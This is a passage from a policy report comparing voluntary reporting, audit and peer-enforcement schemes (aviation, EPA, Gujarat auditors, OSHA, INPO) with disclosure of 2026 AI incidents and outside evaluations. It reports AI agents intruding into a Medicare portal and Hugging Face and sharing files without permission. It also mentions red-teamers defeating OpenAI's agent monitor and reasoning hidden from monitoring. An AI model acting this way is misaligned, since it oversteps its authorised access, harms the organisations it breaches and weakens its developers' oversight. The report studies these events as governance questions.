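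The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009) argued that accidents should not qualify for protected reporting, because the authorities investigate them anyway and would learn little from a protected report. The FAA replied that employees might be more candid in such a report than in an interview with investigators. The auditors disagreed, saying that aviation professionals already have a responsibility to be candid with federal investigators.

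The auditors also found that some committee members and employees regarded the programme as an amnesty. In FAA surveys, 50% of respondents reported this perception in 2005, 16% in 2006 and 25% in 2007, although the 2006 survey had only 12 participants. Some pilots objected even to interviews or retraining. Delta's pilots withdrew from the programme for two years over such disputes, and pilots at American Airlines, US Airways and Comair also left. Airlines need retraining to correct the errors that employees report, but employees may stop reporting errors if they experience retraining as punishment.

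The FAA made little use of the reports it did get. One airline received 310 in one quarter, and the FAA's summary listed three safety improvements but did not describe the nature of the other reports. Problems such as flying at the wrong altitude reappeared quarter after quarter without further examination, and nobody combined the reports to look for national trends.

Later audits found more data but the same restriction on its use. By 2013, a shared system contained more than 136,000 ASAP reports and had 44 member airlines, which removed the names of crews and companies before submitting data. But the FAA barred its own airline inspectors from using the confidential part. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) reported that 74% of the inspectors and analysts who knew of the system said access to national trends would improve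 their oversight. In a follow-up audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the system covered 99% of airline operations but inspectors still could not see the trends.

The reason for this restriction is that airlines might stop volunteering data if inspectors could use it against them. That is a good reason to withhold individual reports but a weaker one to withhold national totals, which reveal little about any one airline.

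### Whether companies that confess go on to comply

ASRS and ASAP mainly protect individuals. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy protects companies, by lowering punitive fines for those that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. Toffel and Short (2011) asked in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* whether such a disclosure is a reliable sign that a company polices itself. Regulators treated disclosure as a reliable sign and shifted their enforcement effort towards other companies.

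Toffel and Short found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance on average. Their 2008 working paper measured this partly by the frequency of abnormal events that caused toxic pollution, which fell. But they found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean records, so regulators could infer less from disclosures by facilities with worse records, which they had more reason to doubt.

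Companies chose whether to disclose, so the improvement may be a selection effect. This possibility matters little to an inspector who is only choosing which plants to visit, but much more to someone deciding whether to offer other companies the same protection.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those found by ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more of them were failures to file required reports. Companies may have kept quiet about serious violations, or paperwork errors may be easier to find in an internal audit.

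### A cyber-threat exchange that lost its contributors

Protection from punishment is of limited use if people see little reason to take part. CISA, the US agency behind the Secure by Design pledge, started Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. Participants voluntarily exchange indicators, which are machine-readable signs of cyberattacks, so that one organisation's warning can protect the others. They mostly report what attackers did, not their own errors, so fear of punishment should deter them less than it deters pilots.

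The exchange nevertheless shrank quickly. A 2024 audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, found that the number of participants fell by 56%, from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to teiss' *CISA Commits to Revitalising Threat Sharing System Following Watchdog Report*. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period, so the average per participant fell by about 84%. The exchange had evidently relied on a few large contributors.

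CISA attributed part of the drop in sharing to a single federal partner that stopped contributing, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The Washington Times (2024) reported that security concerns involving CISA itself caused the programme's troubles. The auditors also blamed weak outreach, because CISA had no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. According to The Record, CISA also could not give a detailed account of the $31 million it spent on information sharing in 2021 and the $35 million it spent in 2022. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, objected that the audit misrepresented part of the programme.

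This had been hard to foresee from membership figures. An earlier audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the number of non-federal participants had reportedly grown by 13% in 2019 and 2020, while CISA made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. By September 2025, CISA still had no final plan for continuing the exchange after the law behind it expired, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

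### AI incidents disclosed in 2026

AI developers began disclosing serious incidents in 2026 without shared rules on what to report or when. The table shows when each incident happened, when the company learned of it and how others found out. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

| Incident | Date of event | Company knew | Disclosure | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI told the agency on 10 September; Australia's prime minister told the public on 24 September | OpenAI's review of past activity after the Hugging Face intrusion |
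| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part later that month | Hugging Face's own disclosure |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear, but it came two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure |
| OpenAI incident involving a wiki | Unclear | Weeks before disclosure | Before 16 September | A Reuters report |
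| OpenAI model uploading a file without permission | October 2025 | Unclear | 16 September | OpenAI's new reporting framework |
| OpenAI agents sharing files online without permission | April | Unclear | 16 September | OpenAI's new reporting framework |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Months after the event | Unclear |

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's coverage give the Hugging Face dates, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* gives the Anthropic dates. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki incident for weeks before the company confirmed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

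The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* gives the dates of the two file incidents, which were among six cases that OpenAI published together. It adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened. Google is not on that list, but it may still have had incidents.

### What the delays show

The Medicare case has the most detailed record, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of correspondence. OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the agent gained access. The company had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI therefore took at most 55 days to discover the incident and at least another 29 to report it. Protection from punishment could have shortened only the delay in reporting. OpenAI would have needed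 to monitor its agents more closely to discover the incident sooner.

OpenAI said it spent the time between discovering the incident and giving notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Aviation's ten-day limit would have expired by 22 August, 19 days before OpenAI sent its email.

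OpenAI was only partly responsible for the further two weeks before the public found out. The company had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident after nine days. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The victim of a breach may also want secrecy, sometimes for good reasons, such as needing time to fix the weakness.

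Still, OpenAI told Australia about a breach that the government's systems had failed to detect. This is the table's best evidence that voluntary disclosure can give outsiders information they would otherwise have missed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

The Hugging Face and wiki incidents became public because someone else disclosed them first. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach while reviewing past activity because of the Hugging Face incident, so one company's disclosure helped to uncover another victim's incident. As the reporting condition predicts, a developer has a stronger reason to disclose an incident if it expects a victim or a journalist to expose it. A company can most easily keep quiet about incidents that no outsider notices.

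The table contains only disclosed incidents, so it cannot show how often incidents happen. OpenAI may have the most entries because it had more incidents, searched harder for them or was more willing to publish them. We also cannot compare how quickly the companies reported, because the date of discovery is missing for most cases. Even in the Medicare case, the dates do not show whether OpenAI waited because it feared punishment, wanted to get the facts right or had no procedure for telling a foreign government.

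On 16 September, OpenAI promised in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* to investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in ways nobody intended. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety teams decide whether to publish it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The Next Web disputed OpenAI's claim that no clear reporting standard existed, pointing out that the company had already signed the EU's Code of Practice.

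OpenAI's framework sets a target of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. It has no fixed timetable for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. These include cases that affect other organisations, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have been one, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reported. The framework is therefore least specific about the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about quickly. OpenAI does intend to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible" in such cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, but a company can always argue that it could not have published sooner.

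Aviation's methods may help AI developers. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use examples from aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary schemes can be important to AI safety. A neutral body could receive reports of near misses from developers or their employees, and it could easily adopt aviation's ten-day limit for filing reports.

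Anonymity would be harder to copy. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but only a few companies could have filed a report about an unreleased frontier model, and rivals might guess which one did. An AI scheme would probably have to rely more on a promise not to punish, and Australia's response shows how difficult that promise would be to make. Its government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI had committed a crime. Asking that is reasonable after an intrusion, but it could discourage the next company from reporting an incident nobody else has noticed.

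## Audits and other outside checks

A company can report only the incidents it notices, and it may choose not to report them. Audits can uncover some of the incidents that go unreported. In an audit, someone outside the responsible management uses stated criteria to check whether the company does what it says. How much an audit uncovers depends largely on who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see and who reads the result.

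| Type of check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The company | The company | Whatever managers decide to examine | Managers, and anyone they tell |
| Peer review | An industry body or other companies | Members, through fees or borrowed staff | What the host will show to rivals | The host, and sometimes the industry body |
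| Company-paid audit | The company | The company | What the contract allows | The company, and others if the contract or a rule requires it |
| Independently assigned audit | A regulator or other outside body | A common fund | What the scheme's rules require | The company and the outside body |
| Government inspection | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | What the law allows, even if the company objects | The government, and sometimes the public |

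The table includes self-assessment only for comparison, because managers who check themselves are not auditing in this sense. Real arrangements can combine features from several rows. For example, an evaluator might refuse a company's money but still need its permission to see anything.

### When plants hired their own auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a certified auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

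But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Since they were paid so little, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 plants for the new system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

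- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

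Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. If auditors rarely reported a clean plant as dirty, the study's averages imply that they missed or hid about 65% of the readings above the limit under the old system and about 14% under the new one. The chance that an audit would reveal a breach, one part of p in the earlier formula, therefore rose from about 0.35 to about 0.86.

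Better auditors do not explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary) below that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of plants at least once. Accurate audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had been unable or unwilling to act on them.

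### Why the effects cannot be separated

An auditor's choice resembles a company's choice about whether to keep a promise. Suppose that an honest report costs the auditor an amount b, in extra work and lost business, and that someone detects a false report with probability d, which then costs the auditor f. If only money matters, honesty pays when

b ≤ d × f.

Random assignment and fixed pay reduce b because a plant can no longer replace an auditor who reports bad news. Repeating some readings raises d, and linking pay to accuracy raises f.

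Each part also depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients, even with some risk of detection. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor with little risk. The higher fee was not enough by itself either. It was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but taking the measurements properly cost about 26,000 more than skipping them, so an auditor interested only in money would have kept the extra fee and invented the readings.

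The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system received the whole package. Separating the effects would have required more groups of plants, such as one with randomly assigned auditors but no repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues offer some evidence that the accuracy bonuses had a separate effect in the second year, but it does not come from a randomised comparison. A government that copied only one part could not assume it would get even a quarter of the benefit.

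The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries. They have still promoted the findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

### Responsible Care after certification

When the chemical industry's Responsible Care scheme made outside certification mandatory in 2005, economists could test whether this improved its results.

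Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna's *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and adjusting for selection effects. On average, certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions.

In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic examined the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. They also found no statistically significant effect of certification. Accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement could have gone undetected, but neither study provides evidence that certification made the scheme much more effective.

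One possible explanation is that a certifier can check only what the rules require. Responsible Care's original codes set no emission levels, so a plant could follow them while polluting as much as before. Auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, measured pollution against a legal limit. American plants also already had to report their toxic releases, so regulators and neighbours may have learned little new from certification.

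The trade association still uses these audits as evidence of its members' commitment. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, the decline can't be attributed to the audits.

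### Workplaces that earned fewer inspections

Government reviewers can also be too lenient. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982 to recognise workplaces with good safety systems and low injury rates. OSHA staff, sometimes helped by trained volunteers from other member workplaces, first visit an applicant for about four days. OSHA then exempts the workplace from routine inspections, and reviews those in the top category, called Star, only every three to five years. Inspectors still come after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

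Membership grew from 1,039 workplaces in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, while OSHA's national office gave its regions recruitment targets. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, then examined whether members still deserved their status. Its report, *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), identified 30 member workplaces where a total of 32 people had died since 2003. OSHA let 17 stay in the programme until their next scheduled review. Five others left voluntarily, five received conditional status for a year, and OSHA had not yet reviewed the remaining three. One workplace kept its Star status despite seven serious safety violations related to a death.

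OSHA often left a workplace's status unchanged after one of these deaths, and its programme files contained no record that staff had reconsidered whether any of the 30 should remain members. The GAO did not compare members' safety with that of similar workplaces, so the deaths do not show that members were more dangerous.

The injury figures were little more trustworthy. In 2007, 12% of members had at least one three-year average injury rate above their industry's average, although membership required low rates. At 35% of the sampled sites with data, the GAO also found that the rates workplaces reported differed from those OSHA noted on its visits. One workplace had reported a rate of zero when the true rate was 1.7 injuries per 100 workers. Some employees told the GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to pressure them not to report injuries.

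OSHA defended the programme by pointing out that members' injury rates were about half their industries' average. But workplaces needed low injury rates to join, so the difference could easily be a selection effect. OSHA had commissioned a study of the programme's effectiveness, but only 34% of the workplaces completed the questionnaire and nobody verified their answers, so it remained unclear whether the programme reduced injuries.

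OSHA accepted that its oversight needed improvement, and its acting head ordered changes (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). OSHA also stopped its review teams from telling a workplace whether they would recommend approval, which may have made it easier for the teams to recommend against approval.

If the review misses a hazard that a routine inspection would have found, the exemption from those inspections makes the hazard harder to detect. An AI scheme would create the same risk if a favourable audit protected a company from government investigation.

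### Who may audit a signatory of the Accord

The White House Accord lets each company choose its auditor. The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence, no testing method and no duty to publish the results.

The strongest criticism of these omissions comes from Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and so has a commercial interest in the issue. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the largest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent reviews of auditors' work. She also wants auditors to state in their reports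 what they did not examine.

These would be improvements, but Gujarat is a reason to doubt they would be enough. Auditors there already needed qualifications and government certification, and their reports were still badly wrong. Desai's proposal for independent quality reviews is closer to what worked in Gujarat, especially if the reviewer repeats some of the auditor's tests instead of just reading the paperwork. Her proposals would do less about an auditor's fear of losing a client, which would also be a problem for Schellman.

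The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees it as a strength of the Accord that developers can choose auditors without government licences. It argues that this avoids the usual problems of licensing and lets audits adapt as the technology changes. A specialist auditor might find a flaw before it causes harm, and the audit record could help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest mistake. Cato also has doubts about the Accord, such as whether a favourable audit would mean that the government will not take legal action.

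Cato's argument is a reasonable case against licensing, since a slow or politically influenced licensing office could exclude the people who best understand frontier models. But evaluators can be assigned independently without government licensing. The six signatories could pay into a common fund and let a body that none of them controls assign each company an evaluator. A second team could then repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model.

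Assigning auditors to AI developers would be harder than it was in Gujarat. Few organisations can test frontier models, and some already work with several of the developers. Companies would also have to entrust valuable secrets to an evaluator they had not chosen. The biggest obstacle is that AI has no agreed safety standard comparable to a legal limit on particulates, so two competent teams could reach different conclusions about whether a model is safe, even if both were assigned independently.

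### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October. Six people from METR, the non-profit that had earlier compared companies' safety frameworks, received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models.

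The last exclusion could be important because a design change that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would make the model harder to monitor, and evaluators might not learn about the change directly. One of Reuters' sources said that evaluators and companies often disagree over information that is both commercially valuable and relevant to risk.

METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Reuters had reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

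Other evaluators get less. Anthropic has three levels of access:

1. Evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report at this level.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
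3. Evaluators have similar publication rights and access comparable to an employee's. METR was the only one at this level in October.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic believes that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. METR has some financial independence because, according to its *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it free access to their models. But Anthropic chose METR, and METR would find it hard to continue the work if Anthropic withdrew its access. An evaluator can therefore have a reason to avoid a serious dispute with a company even if the company doesn't pay it.

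Anthropic has granted independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks, and it compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates the arrangement's independence, because a bank cannot choose its regulator's examiners. Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

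Krell is right that six people cannot read everything, but they may not have to. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated only one reading in five, and auditors could not predict which ones. A small team can have a similar effect if it chooses what to check and the company cannot prepare for that choice.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend.

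| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | The scope is narrower than METR proposed, and a second assessment depends on further agreement |
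| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | The first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings |

These agreements give outsiders a good deal of information. OpenAI says evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training, depending on the task (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes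 Apollo's right to explain publicly how such limits affected its work as an essential part of the agreement.

The agreements still fall short of what Altman promised. The blogger objects that the projects are short, that evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which an auditor would normally do. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also regard the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman's pledge should already have given them. All three may resent the company, but they worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and know how such work is done.

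OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. This may be accurate, since the Accord does not require employee-level access, but it also lets OpenAI measure itself against the easier of two overlapping promises. By late November, Anthropic had carried out its pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI had taken a useful first step towards its own. OpenAI could still widen the access in later projects, and it has already agreed with Transluce that they intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027.

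### What outsiders have seen and found

METR's earlier work shows what evaluators can achieve with less access than an employee has. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, it saw five passages omitted from the public version, read a draft of the company's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The updated review covered changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR (2026) published both this review and the original, so readers could compare them.

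Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR information for a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might act against them. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers cannot verify this, but the statement makes the report much more useful than one that does not mention redactions.

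The clearest evidence that outsiders find things companies miss came in October 2026. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. METR reported that they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI had a strong interest in finding these itself after the Hugging Face incident, so its failure to do so is a good argument for outside testing. However, the test covered only one safeguard and could not establish that the rest of OpenAI's controls were sound.

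Government institutes have also tested models before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had worked with the US and UK institutes as well as private evaluators. It said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. But when a government body tests a model by agreement, the developer can refuse or limit access, so the body does not have an inspector's power.

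Outsiders often cannot tell how much weight to give a particular test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators often have limited access to the model, little information and little time, which can make their tests less rigorous. Because the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, they propose a common way to describe types and levels of access. This would help prevent companies from presenting a week spent questioning a finished chatbot as equivalent to months spent examining its training data.

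The day before Anthropic announced their arrangement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews may be especially valuable because employees often know which risks a company's documents omit. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo makes such interviews less useful to the public, because Apollo can publish what it hears only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish the facts another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal.

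## Penalties imposed by peers, customers and gatekeepers

An evaluator may find and publish a breach, but the company loses nothing unless somebody responds. Even without government action, other companies can expel it from their scheme, insurers can raise its premiums, customers can leave, and gatekeepers, who control access to a market, can shut it out.

A private penalty is credible only under three conditions. Somebody must be able to see the breach. Some party must be willing to act on it, although punishing a company usually costs the punisher something too. And the offender must stand to lose something it cannot easily replace. These conditions correspond to p, q and L in the earlier compliance condition. Older schemes differ widely in how well they meet them:

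| Scheme | How breaches come to light | Who can act | What an offender can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Inspections by its staff and by peers from other plants | Fellow chief executives, an insurer, the institute's board | Standing among peers, cheaper insurance, finally membership |
| Browser makers' lists of trusted certificate companies | Public logs and incident reports | Each browser maker | Access to most web users |
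| MANRS, a pledge on internet routing | Public routing data, but its reports on members are private | The organisers, who have not enforced the rules rigorously | Very little |
| Bangladesh Accord | Independent factory inspections | Brands against factories, unions against brands | Orders for factories, money for brands |
| Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety | Factory inspections | Brands against factories | Orders for factories, mainly reputation for brands |

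### How nuclear operators police each other

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania damaged a reactor's fuel. Every company licensed to operate or build a commercial US nuclear plant has belonged to it continuously, and it now has 22 members. INPO describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants.

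Nuclear utilities had good reason to care about each other's safety, because another accident could turn the public and the government against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. Operators also share financial risk, because the Price-Anderson Act requires all of them to contribute if the damage from a major accident at any plant exceeds the private insurance, according to Reddy's newsletter on insurance and AI.

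Companies with a shared fate may still be unwilling to confront an offender. Suppose an accident at one utility would cost each of the other 21 members $50 million, and the utility's neglect adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an accident. The neglect then costs each of the others an expected $500,000 a year. If confronting the utility costs $2 million, no member would do it alone. But together they lose an expected $10.5 million a year, so it pays them to fund an institute to do it for them. INPO has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from dues based on how many plant sites and reactors each member has.

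INPO's pressure on a plant builds up in steps:

1. Inspectors visit about every two years. Full reviews, which have usually involved 18 to 25 experts, alternate with visits by smaller teams.
2. The inspectors compare the plant with standards that often go beyond the law. They also watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies.
3. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5, and the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive.
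4. INPO checks whether the utility has corrected the problems. Between visits it monitors the plant's data, and it gives weaker plants more attention and help.

Many of the inspectors work in the industry. Employees on loan from utilities and similar organisations make up about a third of INPO's technical staff, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 more people for short assignments in 2025. These borrowed staff know where a plant's weaknesses are likely to be, and they take what they learn back to their own plants.

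At a closed session of INPO's annual conference, chief executives also see a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. A low ranking is embarrassing in front of the few people who fully understand what it means.

Low scores can also cost members money. INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, which looks for problems that could affect whether it can insure a member. INPO says its evaluations also affect members' insurance rates.

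If a utility still does not respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. INPO says it has dealt with past offenders through their chief executives and boards, or by calling them before INPO's board. Suspension would probably do the utility serious harm, partly because it would alert the insurer and the regulator to a problem.

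INPO keeps plant reports confidential and expects members not to use its documents in lawsuits. This makes it easier for employees to speak frankly, as with the protected reports in aviation. But people who live near a plant cannot find out its score. In Bovens' terms, INPO makes utilities accountable to their peers but very little to the public.

The regulator partly makes up for this. INPO tells a utility about any problem the utility must legally report to the NRC, and makes sure the NRC learns of any violation the utility does not report. The NRC also receives some of INPO's operating data and can observe some inspections if the utility agrees. An independent board accredits training programmes to standards that the NRC recognises as meeting its training rule, so a utility that loses accreditation may also have trouble with the NRC.

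### Whether INPO made plants safer

At the end of 2024, the median US plant was available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates were near their lowest ever levels, and far fewer plants had low INPO scores than before. But emergency reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO also says the industry's goal of halving the number of consequential events from its 2021 level is "proving to be challenging".

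These figures come from INPO's own account, and owners would want high availability even without INPO because a plant earns more when it runs more of the time. More importantly, every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how the accident also led to more regulations and stricter enforcement. These changes began at about the same time as INPO, so their effects are hard to separate from INPO's.

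Neither system caught everything. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) complained that 76 high-priority safety improvements were still missing across at least 62 plants. It blamed the NRC for declaring problems resolved without verifying the repairs. POGO was a critic of the industry, and the list was the NRC's responsibility more than INPO's, but 17 years of peer pressure had evidently not led utilities to make all these improvements on their own.

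INPO probably helped. It gave utilities detailed information about their weaknesses and several reasons to correct them. Rees's history attributes much of the industry's transformation to self-regulation, but a history of how an industry changed cannot be used to estimate how many accidents INPO prevented. Simpson and colleagues also regard industry consortia as key to safety improvements in aviation and nuclear power, but they address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, so they do not treat an industry body as enough by itself.

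### When browsers stop trusting a certificate company

Browser makers can impose a much harsher penalty than INPO can, without help from a regulator. When someone visits a website, the browser checks a digital certificate that confirms the site's identity. Companies called certificate authorities sell these certificates, and each browser maker decides which authorities to trust. If a browser maker stops trusting an authority, its users see a security warning when they visit a site with one of that authority's new certificates. Google's Chrome had about 65% of the browser market in 2024, according to DigiCert's *Entrust situation*, so few websites would buy a certificate that Chrome rejects.

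The rules are public and fairly precise. The CA/Browser Forum sets requirements for how certificate authorities verify a website's identity and manage the secret keys behind its certificate, as AppViewX's *How Does Google Chrome Make The Decision To Distrust A Certificate Authority?* explains.

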